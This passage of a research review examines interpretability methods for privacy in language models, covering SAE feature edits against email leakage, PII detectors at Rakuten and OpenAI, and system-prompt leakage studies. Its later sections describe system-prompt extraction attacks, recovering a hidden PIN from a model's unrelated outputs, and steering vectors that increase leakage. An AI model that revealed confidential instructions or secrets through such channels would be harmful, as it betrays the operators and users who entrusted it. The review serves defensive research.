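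### Harm, refusal and caution

Batra and colleagues did not compare SALT's vector with a direction for harm, refusal or caution, so it is unclear whether the vector acts specifically on privacy. The abstract of *PrivGate* mentions no such comparison for its signal either. When Green and colleagues made models reason for longer, two of the three shared less of what they should have shared as well as less of what they shouldn't. A vector for general caution could have the same effect, and Llama's lower usefulness would be consistent with that. Counting how often models refuse requests unrelated to personal data, with and without SALT's vector, would test whether the vector makes them more cautious in general.

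What PrivGate's signal tracks matters less to a developer than to someone studying what models represent. The signal only has to flag the right cases, because the model makes the decision in the reasoning that follows. A signal for sensitive topics could do that well, though it would trigger some unnecessary reasoning, while a harm signal might miss many polite disclosures. PrivGate's success on PrivacyLens is therefore evidence against a pure harm signal but is compatible with a topic signal.

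## Editing sparse autoencoder features to stop disclosure

SALT and PrivGate deal with private details that a model reads in its prompt. A model can also disclose details it memorised in training, such as the email address of someone whose messages were in the training data. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Razi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this kind of leak to zero in two small models by editing the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But the edited features may represent only what an email address looks like, and the experiment does not show that they distinguish a private address from a public one.

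### Privacy neurons

Earlier researchers looked for memorised details in neurons, the individual units of a network's layers. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails made public during an investigation of the energy company. To find "privacy neurons", they raised each neuron from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of a memorised phone number. Setting the 200 highest-scoring neurons to zero lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.7 to 9.8. Exposure measures how highly the model ranks a number among possible numbers, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a typical number fell about sixtyfold in the ranking. The average was still far above the 1.6 measured in a BERT that had never seen the emails.

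Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained a mask that switches off neurons in GPT-Neo, a small open model, so that it forgets identifiers but remembers other text. The mask had to switch off about 3.5% of the neurons to remove nearly all the memorised identifiers, but the model's memory for other text began to decline at 2%. The sets of neurons found for one type of identifier overlapped heavily with each other and less with the sets for other types. But in a dataset of human rights judgments, the four types were people, places, dates and laws. Laws aren't private, so the method seems to find neurons for kinds of string. These neurons affect whether a model recalls identifiers, while the weights that Qian, Liu and colleagues found to matter for both privacy and fairness affect how a model answers questions about privacy.

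A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off has side effects. Frikha and colleagues expected SAE features to be more specific targets.

### How PrivacyScalpel edits a model

Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma2-2b and Meta's Llama2-7b on the Enron emails. To choose a layer to edit, they trained a probe at each layer to separate web texts that contain an email address from texts that don't. In Gemma, the probe at layer 9 was the most accurate, at 94.7%, but the probe at the first layer reached 92.9% and none fell below 91.5%. The labels came from a search for strings that look like email addresses, so the probes learned to detect such strings. Most of the signal was available before the model had done much processing.

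They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the chosen layer. This SAE keeps the 512 largest entries of *z*, the list of feature activities, and sets the rest to zero instead of penalising the size of *z*.

To choose features, they ran the model on 1,538 Enron texts with email addresses, recorded the features' activity from the start of each address, and ranked the features by strength. They tried two kinds of edit:

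ablation: z′ᵢ = 0 if feature i is among the k strongest, otherwise z′ᵢ = zᵢ
steering: z′ = z + αv

The decoder turns z′ back into an activation, which replaces *h* in the model. Both edits affect only the latest token at each generation step, and steering changes only features that are already active. Frikha and colleagues obtained *v* in three ways: from the weights of a probe that detects texts with addresses, from a similar probe restricted to the strongest features, and from the difference in means between texts with and without addresses. A negative α pushes the model away from texts with addresses.

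Frikha and colleagues prompted the model with 3,300 names in four templates, such as "The email address of [name] is", and counted a leak whenever it gave the right address. They measured usefulness as the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The table shows Gemma's results for editing features and for making the same edits directly to the layer's activations, which they call neurons.

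| Edit to Gemma2-2b | Leakage, features | Usefulness, features | Leakage, neurons | Usefulness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| Ablate 100 | 3.72% | 58.54 | 4.58% | 58.10 |
| Ablate 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| Ablate 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Steer with the restricted probe, α = −300 | 0.00% | 58.19 | 0.03% | 58.07 |
| Steer with the difference in means, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |

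Without an edit, Gemma gave the right address for about 680 of the 13,200 prompts, or 5%. Steering with the restricted probe stopped all of these leaks and kept 99.4% of the model's usefulness, or 99.0% compared with the model before Frikha and colleagues inserted the SAE. Unedited Llama leaked less, on about 3% of prompts. Ablating 2,000 features also stopped its leaks and lowered its usefulness score from 65.8 to 64.6.

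Frikha and colleagues conclude that editing features works better than editing neurons. The ablation results support this, since removing 1,000 features stopped nearly all the leaks and removing 1,000 neurons stopped fewer than half. But the advantage almost disappears with the best steering method. There, editing neurons allowed about four leaks in 13,200 prompts and reduced usefulness by a further 0.12 points. With the difference in means, editing neurons preserved more usefulness than editing features did.

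The usefulness scores also change surprisingly little when the model is damaged. Gemma2-2b's residual stream has 2,304 entries, so ablating 2,000 neurons erases 87% of the latest token's activation at that layer. Usefulness fell by only 3.4 points, to 55.4, while guessing would score about 33. The drop may be small because later layers can still use the earlier tokens, which the edit doesn't change. A test whose score changes so little after such a large deletion can't show that an edit to a few features is precise.

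### Private addresses and other addresses

Frikha and colleagues ranked features by their strength on texts with addresses, without subtracting their strength on other texts. Some of the features they ablated may therefore be active on almost any text. The steering vectors do come from a comparison with other texts, but this leaves two possibilities:

text with an address − text without one = format of an address + anything specific to private addresses

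To separate these, an experimenter would need addresses that are not private, such as a shop's published help-desk address or an invented one in a story. Frikha and colleagues tested neither. The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What the model writes | Privacy violation? | Blocked if the features encode format? | Blocked if they encode privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's address, memorised in training | yes | yes | yes |
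| A shop's help-desk address | no | yes | no |
| The user's own address, in the user's signature | no | yes | no |
| The patient's depression, in the clinic's email to the employer | yes | no | yes |

PrivacyScalpel tests for leakage of only the memorised address, where the predictions agree. Its usefulness tests can't distinguish the predictions either, because a model that could no longer write any email address could still answer science questions and would keep its full score.

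One of Frikha and colleagues' results favours the explanation that the features encode the format of email addresses. When they repeated the selection with 1% of the texts, about 15, ablating 1,000 features still reduced leakage to 0.05%. They had also removed the test addresses from the texts used to develop the edits. Features chosen from 15 texts can hardly encode which of 3,300 other people's addresses are private, so they more likely encode something that most email addresses share.

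A detector of address-like strings can be useful, and Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect identifiers instead of suppressing them. To suppress addresses, though, a developer could block any output that matches an email address pattern. In Frikha and colleagues' tests, this filter would presumably stop every leak without making the model less useful. Editing features might do better if it also kept the model from spelling out an address in words, as in "jane dot smith at", but Frikha and colleagues didn't try this or compare their method with a filter.

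The models may have guessed some of the leaked addresses rather than memorised them. Many addresses combine a first name, a last name and a common domain, and the attack prompts include the name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this with the mGPT models in 32 languages. When a model completed an email address correctly, the preceding text already contained a string matching 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when the model failed. The success rate fell almost to zero when they considered only prompts that contained little of the address. Fine-tuning on Enron may have made Frikha and colleagues' models memorise more than mGPT did, so the share of guesses among their leaks is unknown. Running the same prompts on the models before fine-tuning would give an estimate.

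### Suppression and damage

An edit can also stop leaks just by disturbing the model. An email address usually takes several tokens, and a leak counts only if the model gets every one right. Suppose that an address has eight tokens and that the model gets each right with probability *p*, independently of the others:

chance of a leak = p⁸

If an edit lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.6, the chance of a leak falls from 66% to under 2%. A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so the same edit may barely reduce accuracy on it. An edit can therefore prevent almost all leaks even if it has no particular connection to addresses or privacy.

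When Frikha and colleagues inserted an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma without editing any features, leakage fell from 5.15% to 3.27%. The SAE's imperfect copy of the activations alone stopped more than a third of the leaks. Inserting the SAE at layer 9 had no such effect, so this does not explain their main result. But because leakage can fall without any edits, the edits need a control, such as ablating equally active features chosen at random, and Frikha and colleagues report none.

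Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, ran controls of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They fine-tuned the models on invented medical notes that end with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address, and trained SAEs at three layers of each. For each layer and type of identifier, they chose the feature whose edit most reduced the identifier's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The edit and its control were

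feature: h′ = h − 2zᵢdᵢ
control: h′ = h − 2|zᵢdᵢ|r

where *dᵢ* is the feature's direction and *r* is a random direction of length 1. Subtracting zᵢdᵢ once would remove the feature, and subtracting it twice pushes the activation equally far the other way.

Seventeen of the 36 edits looked successful by the usual standard, a drop in log-probability. Only one of them also moved the identifier far down the model's ranking of possible tokens and had at least five times the effect of the random direction on both measures. At layer 20 of Gemma, the chosen feature lowered the average log-probability of names by 2.8, but random directions lowered it by 7.5. Lee and colleagues tried 20 other SAE features there with the same size of push, and all of them had a stronger effect than the chosen one. Editing the chosen feature also reduced Gemma's accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 60.5%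 to 34.5%.

At three of the nine layers, the same feature ranked highest for names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. Its effects were inconsistent, so it may not be a general feature for personal identifiers. In Qwen, the edit lowered the log-probability of names by 1.9 but raised that of email addresses by 1.1, which would make email leaks more likely.

The only successful edit was to a feature for names at layer 16 of Llama. It lowered the log-probability of names by 1.06, while editing random directions or the 20 other features had almost no effect. The edit worked in nine prompt formats, including one in Korean, and accuracy on three knowledge tests stayed within a point of the original. Edits to SAE features can therefore be specific. But Lee and colleagues tested only patients' names, and the feature might respond just as strongly to the doctor's name or a film star's.

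Their experiment is a limited check on PrivacyScalpel. They edited one feature at a time, while Frikha and colleagues edited up to 2,000. They also made sure that no identifier in the tests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had no memorised test identifiers for an edit to suppress. The results therefore show how edits affect a model's tendency to write plausible identifiers, not its tendency to leak memorised ones. They still show that a fall in log-probability is poor evidence that an edit is specific, because a random push often produces a larger fall.

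Success with an SAE also doesn't show that its features have the meanings researchers give them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when probes used five features. Lee and colleagues recommend looking for circuits, the connected parts of a model that together produce an output. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach and found that circuits for leaking identifiers persisted after existing defences. Altering the circuits reduced leakage, but a circuit that produces email addresses could also be specific to that format.

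### Steering towards harmlessness

PrivacyScalpel's tests don't include harmful requests, so they can't show whether its edits affect harm as well as privacy. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) scored steered replies separately for privacy and several kinds of harm. But the steering vector targeted harmlessness in general, so the experiment can show only how steering against harm affects privacy.

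Morise had a model with less safety training write harmful and harmless replies to the same harmful prompts. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored every reply from 0 to 5 on eleven qualities, including privacy. A reply counted as harmful if its lowest score was 1 or lower, and as harmless if its lowest score was 4 or higher. Morise kept 7,916 replies of each kind.

The model that Morise steered was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an SAE of 65,536 features in a middle layer. For each feature, Morise measured how often it is active on the harmful replies, *p*, and on the harmless ones, *q*. The difference between the two sets is the sum over features of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

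j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)
H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero for a feature that is equally common in both sets, and largest for one that is always active in one set and never in the other. Adding a small vector *v* to the activations changes how often feature *i* is active roughly in proportion to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Wv)ᵢ

where *W* is the SAE's encoder. The method builds *v* from ten features, adding at each step the one that most quickly moves the whole pattern of activity away from the harmful replies and towards the harmless ones. It therefore chooses a feature for its effect on the whole pattern, and the feature itself need not be much more common in either set. Only four of the ten had an obvious connection with safety or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", and none of the printed examples concerns anyone's personal information.

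Morise then steered Llama's replies to 100 jailbreak prompts. The table gives average scores from the same judge, where higher is better.

| Quality | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.47 | 4.86 |
| Legal compliance | 4.51 | 4.89 |
| Ethical compliance | 4.38 | 4.85 |
| No harassing language | 4.67 | 4.93 |
| Privacy preservation | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| No sensitive disclosure | 4.07 | 4.11 |

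Scores for harmlessness, legal compliance and harassment all improved, while the privacy score stayed the same. This is weak evidence that privacy is separate from harm, because privacy already averaged 4.95 out of 5 over 100 replies and had almost no room to improve. The prompts came from general jailbreak collections, and the one Morise prints asks how to conduct insider trading. Even a harmful reply to that prompt is unlikely to disclose anyone's personal details.

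The scoring guide for sensitive disclosure covers secrets such as passwords and access keys. Neutral text gets a 4. A reply gets a 5 only if it actively prevents a disclosure, for example by refusing to reveal a key or blacking it out, so a reply with no disclosure to prevent can't score above 4. The average of 4.07 therefore probably means that most replies contained no secrets either before or after steering.

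The privacy score would also be a poor measure of privacy violations on better prompts. Its scoring guide deducts points for personal details and sensitive records regardless of who receives them, so the patient's conversation with a doctor could lose as many points as the clinic's email to the employer.

Morise's method could test whether privacy is separate from harm if the two sets of replies differed only in privacy. For example, both sets could answer ConfAIde's Tier 3 scenarios, with one revealing the friend's secret and the other keeping it. The experimenter would steer the model towards the replies that keep the secret, then measure leaks in new scenarios, harmlessness on the jailbreak prompts, and whether the model still shares information when it should. If leaks fell while harmlessness stayed near 4.47, where it has room to rise, that would be evidence of a privacy signal separate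 from harm.

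## Detecting personal identifiers at Rakuten

PrivacyScalpel edits SAE features to stop a model from writing email addresses. A system at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer and technology company, uses SAE features only to find personal identifiers, which other software can then remove. Customers type names and addresses into messages to Rakuten's AI agent, and the company wants these removed before the messages reach the outside firms whose models it uses. Goodfire built the detector with Rakuten and described it in October 2025 as the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model.

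The detector is accurate and cheap to run, which is good evidence that companies can monitor text for identifiers. It is much weaker evidence that models represent privacy, because the detector labels strings regardless of who will receive them. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, and its page for prospective customers, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, presents the project as a success for its commercial platform, Ember.

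### One message, token by token

Suppose a customer writes: "My father, Kenji Mori, starts chemotherapy on Monday. Please deliver his order to 3-8 Midori-cho and call 090-0000-1234."

1. A separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. It writes no reply.
2. At the end of layer 12, each token has an activation of 4,096 numbers. An SAE turns these into 32,768 features, keeps the strongest and sets the rest to zero.
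3. A random forest gives each token one of five labels: name, address, phone, email or none. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain feature is above 0.4.
4. Rakuten's software removes the labelled tokens, leaving "My father, [name], starts chemotherapy on Monday. Please deliver his order to [address] and call [phone]."

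The illness stays in the message because no label covers it. This does little harm here, since the model provider can no longer easily tell whose father is ill. But a message about "the mayor's chemotherapy" contains none of the four kinds of identifier and would pass through unchanged.

The customer has a good reason to give Rakuten a delivery address. Rakuten decided in advance that its providers shouldn't receive such details, and the detector only finds the strings that rule covers. Using one rule for every message is sensible when the recipient is always an outside provider. It would not work for the clinic, because the detector would label the patient's name both in a letter to the specialist and in the email to the employer.

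We also can't learn from this system how Rakuten's agent represents a message, because the detector uses activations from a different model. NeuroFilter and PrivGate, by contrast, use the agent's own activations. Rakuten's detector is in effect a text classifier built on the middle layer of a language model.

### From synthetic messages to real ones

Rakuten didn't want to train the detector on customers' personal data, and Goodfire had no access to the production messages. So they trained it entirely on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The real messages varied more in length and format than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of identifiers.

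Training a probe on too much generated text can make it worse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails plus others written by GPT-4o-mini. Using generated emails to double the number of spam examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using them to multiply the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

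Goodfire compared the SAE probe with an ordinary probe on the raw activations, attention probes, and a DeBERTa model that it fine-tuned for the task. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, and DeBERTa is a much smaller language model than Llama. On real messages, the SAE probe kept far more of its recall (the share of identifiers it finds) than the ordinary probe did, and the attention probes fell between the two.

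DeBERTa was as good as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. A match is exact if the first and last tokens are right, and partial if at least half of the identifier's tokens are labeled as any type of identifier, even the wrong type. So for some identifiers, DeBERTa covered at least half of the tokens while the SAE probe covered less than half. This matters because a filter that leaves most of an address visible has largely failed.

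Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that probes are easier to extend. Once Llama is running, a company can add a probe for account numbers at little extra expense and without affecting the existing probe, whereas retraining DeBERTa to detect them might make it worse at finding names.

### The same model as a judge

Goodfire also prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the identifiers itself. Its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model's activations. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged items that really are identifiers:

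F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Goodfire concludes that a model's activations can contain a lot of information that prompting doesn't bring out. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the judge was an off-the-shelf model that was only prompted. A small model may also recognise every name and still make mistakes when it has to write out exactly where each one begins and ends. DeBERTa's results suggest that training on the task accounts for much of the gap. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a Llama model fine-tuned to write its answers. Goodfire also doesn't state in the text of its post which test set produced the two scores, so 96% may not be the figure for real messages.

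Two larger models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, performed about as well as the probe when prompted, but cost about 10 and 500 times as much, respectively. Both are 2025 models, so these ratios are out of date. The probe is cheaper because it uses a small model that generates no text. The SAE doesn't contribute to the saving, so an ordinary probe would be just as cheap, and DeBERTa would probably cost even less.

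### SAE features or raw activations

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE probe won, because most earlier work had found the opposite. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets, and the SAE probes won on only 2.2% of them. A further test on 60 of the datasets let the SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. The SAE probes then won 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

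SAE probes also generalized less well to test data that differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.99 even on the new prompts. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts. An ordinary probe's AUROC on these prompts was also 0.04 to 0.05 lower when it used the SAE's reconstruction, *ĥ*, instead of *h*, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

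The SAE was still useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones responded to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed such differences in format before training the final probes. This may be one reason their linear probe transferred so much better than the harm probes in *False Sense of Security*.

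An SAE computes its features *z* from the activations *h*, so anything a classifier learns from *z*, some classifier could in principle learn from *h*. The SAE can only make the information easier to learn from limited or unrepresentative data, and there are several explanations for why it did so at Rakuten.

Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole texts, while Rakuten needed a label for every token. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) also labelled each token, with one of seven topics. Classifiers on raw activations had to be several times larger to match those on SAE features, which suggests that SAE features make this kind of task easier. But raw activations can be enough for finding identifiers. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), a probe given a long document's activations merged into one vector detected personal data with 72% accuracy, while two methods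 that kept track of position reached 100%, all without an SAE. The test was easy, though, because the researchers made the positive cases by inserting text from another dataset, so a detector could have succeeded by detecting text that didn't belong.

A decision tree splits on one number at a time, which suits SAE features better than raw activations. Each SAE feature may stand for one concept, whereas a concept in raw activations is usually spread over many numbers. Goodfire partly controlled for this by trying several classifiers on each kind of input and keeping the best.

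Goodfire's SAE was narrower than most earlier ones, with 8 features per activation dimension instead of 32. Goodfire suspects that wider SAEs split concepts into pieces that generalise poorly. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results from a wider SAE, but it also had fewer active features per token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of active features mattered more than the width.

On synthetic data, the SAE probe beat the ordinary probe in Japanese and mixed-language tests, but not in English-only tests. The English result agrees with the earlier studies. Goodfire trained its main SAE on both languages, which may have helped it avoid features that work in only one language, such as the "living room" feature.

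Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, favoured **noisy data** as the explanation in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview from February 2026. Goodfire's experiments with deliberately wrong labels support this, since the SAE probe generally did better. However, Kantamneni and colleagues gave random wrong labels to up to half of their training examples and found no overall advantage for SAEs.

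In the same interview, Deng said that probes on raw activations had often beaten SAE probes in Goodfire's other work on detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal identifiers, so the Rakuten result is an exception. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies differ in their inputs, classifiers and baselines.

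It is also unclear what it would mean if SAE probes did worse than other probes. The researcher Sam Marks, replying to Smith and colleagues online, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. Smith and colleagues doubt that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts. They note that the SAE's few clear successes tend to involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression, a code for matching patterns in text. Email addresses and phone numbers are simple too. Whether a disclosure violates privacy is more like harmful intent, so the SAE's success at Rakuten gives little reason to expect that it would help detect violations.

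### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free, downloadable detector, in April 2026. OpenAI built it from a small language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that labels the current token, letting the model use the words on both sides of that token, and training it on labelled text. OpenAI uses a version of the filter internally, and AWS announced the filter for its cloud customers in July (*OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available*, 2026).

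| | Rakuten's detector | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Llama 3.1 8B, not retrained | 1.5 billion parameters, retrained for the task |
| Context for each token | earlier words only | words on both sides |
| Labels | name, address, phone, email | the same four, plus dates, web addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords |
| To add a label | train another probe | fine-tune the filter again |
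| F1 | 96% | 96% |

The two F1 scores aren't comparable because they come from different data, and Goodfire counted whole identifiers while OpenAI counted tokens. When whole identifiers are counted, Privacy Filter scored 92.6% on the benchmark OpenAI used. On a separate synthetic test in Japanese, its F1 was 88%.

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports how much the filter depends on clues such as "my home landline number". The table shows the filter's recall.

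| Identifier | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Date | 22% | 89% | 50% |

The filter can recognise an email address from its format alone, which makes it more plausible that PrivacyScalpel's features also encode only the format. For phone numbers and dates, the filter needs context, and even with context it can make mistakes. In the example on OpenAI's release page, it masks the date of a product launch, although the date label is meant for dates that identify a private person.

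That definition is closer to a concept of privacy than Rakuten's labels are. Privacy Filter's email label covers email addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person, so the filter should not label a shop's help-desk address. OpenAI has also trained an internal version with separate labels for private and public physical addresses, such as an official state residence for the public label.

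OpenAI's filter still doesn't take the recipient into account, and OpenAI leaves it to the surrounding system to decide what to do with the identifiers it finds. Whose identifiers count also depends on the labels. OpenAI tested the filter on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions in which only the asker's identifiers are labeled. The filter's F1 was about 54%, partly because it also flagged the identifiers of other people mentioned in the questions. Fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training data raised the F1 to 96%.

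## Confidential system prompts, secrets and secrecy features

A company that runs a chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. The instructions may only tell the model to act as a babysitter or a travel agent, but the company may still want to keep them from competitors. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out that a leaked system prompt is valuable to an attacker because it contains privileged information, even if its content isn't harmful.

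This makes confidential information a useful test. If a model's activations show that a babysitter's instructions are about to leak, the signal can't be a response to illness, names or toxic language. It could still be a response to a suspicious request.

Suppose a clinic's agent has a system prompt that contains the code to the medicine cabinet, 4071, and an instruction to keep the code private. The agent's activations might encode the digits (the content), the fact that the code is private (its secrecy), or whether the next reply will give the code away (the intention to reveal it). Testing for each one requires a different comparison.

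| What the model might encode | What the texts should vary | What they should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the code | the order and the request |
| Secrecy | whether the code is private or posted on the wall | the code and the request |
| Intention | whether the reply gives the code away | the code, the order and the kind of request |

The evidence is strong for content and fairly good for intention, but there is little for secrecy, the part that matters most for privacy.

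### The digits of a hidden PIN

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, described it as a password and told the model not to reveal it. They asked the model for ten random even numbers. For each of the PIN's four positions, they trained a linear probe on activations from 90 PINs and tested it on 30 others. At the first token of the reply, the best probe identified the first digit with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy averaged about 80% over the four positions. In another small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, the first-digit probe was 100% accurate.

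Accuracy was 4.2% in a control without a password in the prompt and 13.5% in one with shuffled labels, so the probes weren't succeeding just because their inputs contained thousands of numbers. But the reported interval of 95.9% to 98.9% overstates the precision of the main result, because the test must have used several activations per PIN, and these are not independent evidence. With only one test per PIN, a single error would have lowered the accuracy to 96.7%.

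Neither control tests for secrecy. The prompt without a password lacks both the number and the order to protect it. A model has to carry information from its prompt in its activations to use it, so the digits of a room number might be just as easy to read from them. Replacing "password" with "room number" and dropping the order to protect it would show whether secrecy makes a difference.

The PIN also influenced the lists of random numbers. Someone with a copy of the model can compare how likely it would be to write the same lists with each possible PIN. Using about 20 lists per PIN, none of which contained the PIN or a near copy, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities. The model had answered an unrelated question and disclosed nothing in the ordinary sense, so a monitor that looks for an intention to reveal a secret might have nothing to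 detect.

Stricter instructions reduced this influence. With the usual instruction, the researchers could tell from a single list which of four PINs the model had, or that it had none, 79.2% of the time. This fell to 44.0% when the prompt warned of an audit for leaks. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model may have been treating the PIN as more secret, or the longer warning may have changed how it chose numbers.

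Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to change the leakage by intervening on the activations. For each PIN, they built a difference-in-means vector from activations with and without the password, then added it while the model ran without the password. This raised detection of the PIN by as much as 80 percentage points. Removing the same kind of direction while the PIN was in the prompt lowered detection by up to 50 points. These were the largest effects in a search over PINs, layers and intervention strengths, and the average effect across the search was about zero.

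The directions may still matter at some layers and strengths even though the average is near zero, since most of the settings may have been unsuitable. But the best result of a large search can look impressive by chance, so the best layer and strength need testing on new PINs. Each direction also combines the digits with the word "password" and the order not to reveal it, so even a reliable effect couldn't be attributed to the content alone. The researchers conclude only that selected directions can affect leakage, and don't present them as a dependable attack or defence.

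Some models may reveal less about a secret in what they write. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), attempts to recover a whole secret from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never beat chance at one secret length, regardless of the amount of training data.

### Predicting that a system prompt will leak

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, looked for signs that a model was about to reveal its system prompt, before it had written anything. They combined 212 publicly available system prompts with 44 requests designed to extract them and sampled 16 replies to each combination. They counted a combination as a leak if any reply disclosed the main contents of the system prompt, even in translation or code. They labelled replies automatically, using text overlap and a language model's judgement, and these labels disagreed with people's on 8 of 500 replies.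 The share of combinations that leaked ranged from 37% in GPT-4o to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They trained linear probes on activations from the last input token in three open models, but not in GPT-4o, whose activations are not available to outsiders. When neither the system prompt nor the request had appeared in the probe's training data, the AUROC was 0.936 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.904 for Qwen-2.5-32B and 0.928 for Llama. All the cases were extraction attempts, so the probes could not have reached these scores just by separating attacks from ordinary questions.

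However, some requests work much better than others. Against Qwen-2.5-7B, the most successful request extracted 211 of the 212 system prompts, and the least successful extracted 3. Based on the published counts for all 44 requests, a score that depended only on which request was used would have an AUROC of 0.86. Only eight requests were new, and although the probe can't have memorised their success rates, it may have learned which kinds of wording tend to work. Calculating the AUROC separately for each request would show what else the probe detects.

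Another experiment suggests that the probe responds to the system prompts as well as the requests. Dong and colleagues rewrote five of the system prompts in ten ways each and put the same 44 requests to all 50 versions. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the number of leaks, and differences in the requests can't explain this because every version received the same ones.

It is less clear that the probe detects an intention to *leak*. The study's example prompts describe a task, such as babysitting or giving travel advice, and contain no instruction to keep the description secret, so a model that repeats one on request breaks no rule. Adding an instruction never to leak the system prompt left Qwen-2.5-7B's leak rate at about 47%, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.897. The probe may therefore detect that the model is about to repeat or translate earlier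 text. Running it on requests to repeat a recipe that the user had pasted into the conversation would test this.

The main experiments also contain no requests that are harmful in other ways, so they can't show whether the signal is specific to confidential text or would also predict that a model will help with a weapon.

### Separating content from disclosure

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, tested content and disclosure separately with a detector called LeakGauge. It adds text to the end of the user's input and measures the probability the model assigns to each added word. A small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. One version adds the opening words of the protected text to test whether the model is likely to continue with that particular content. The other adds a general statement that the model will give its system prompt.

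The general statement worked better, with an AUROC of at least 0.944 in all eleven models, even when both the attacks and the protected texts were new. The researchers then translated the protected texts into Japanese while leaving the added sentences in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.65 for the content version but stayed at about 0.98 for the general version. A signal for disclosure can therefore remain when a signal for the exact words mostly disappears.

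This detector learned to separate attacks from ordinary questions, whether or not the attacks succeeded. A high score could mean that the user is asking about the system prompt, even if the model will refuse. Some of the signal doesn't depend on mentioning disclosure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the general statement with a sentence about planning a weekend trip, the AUROC fell by 0.178 on average, to about 0.8.

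Their steering experiment bears more directly on what the model discloses. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a difference-in-means vector that points from unsuccessful attacks to successful ones generally raised both LeakGauge's score and the share of the protected text in the reply, and subtracting it lowered both. The direction evidently affects disclosure, but a direction for repeating earlier text could have the same effect.

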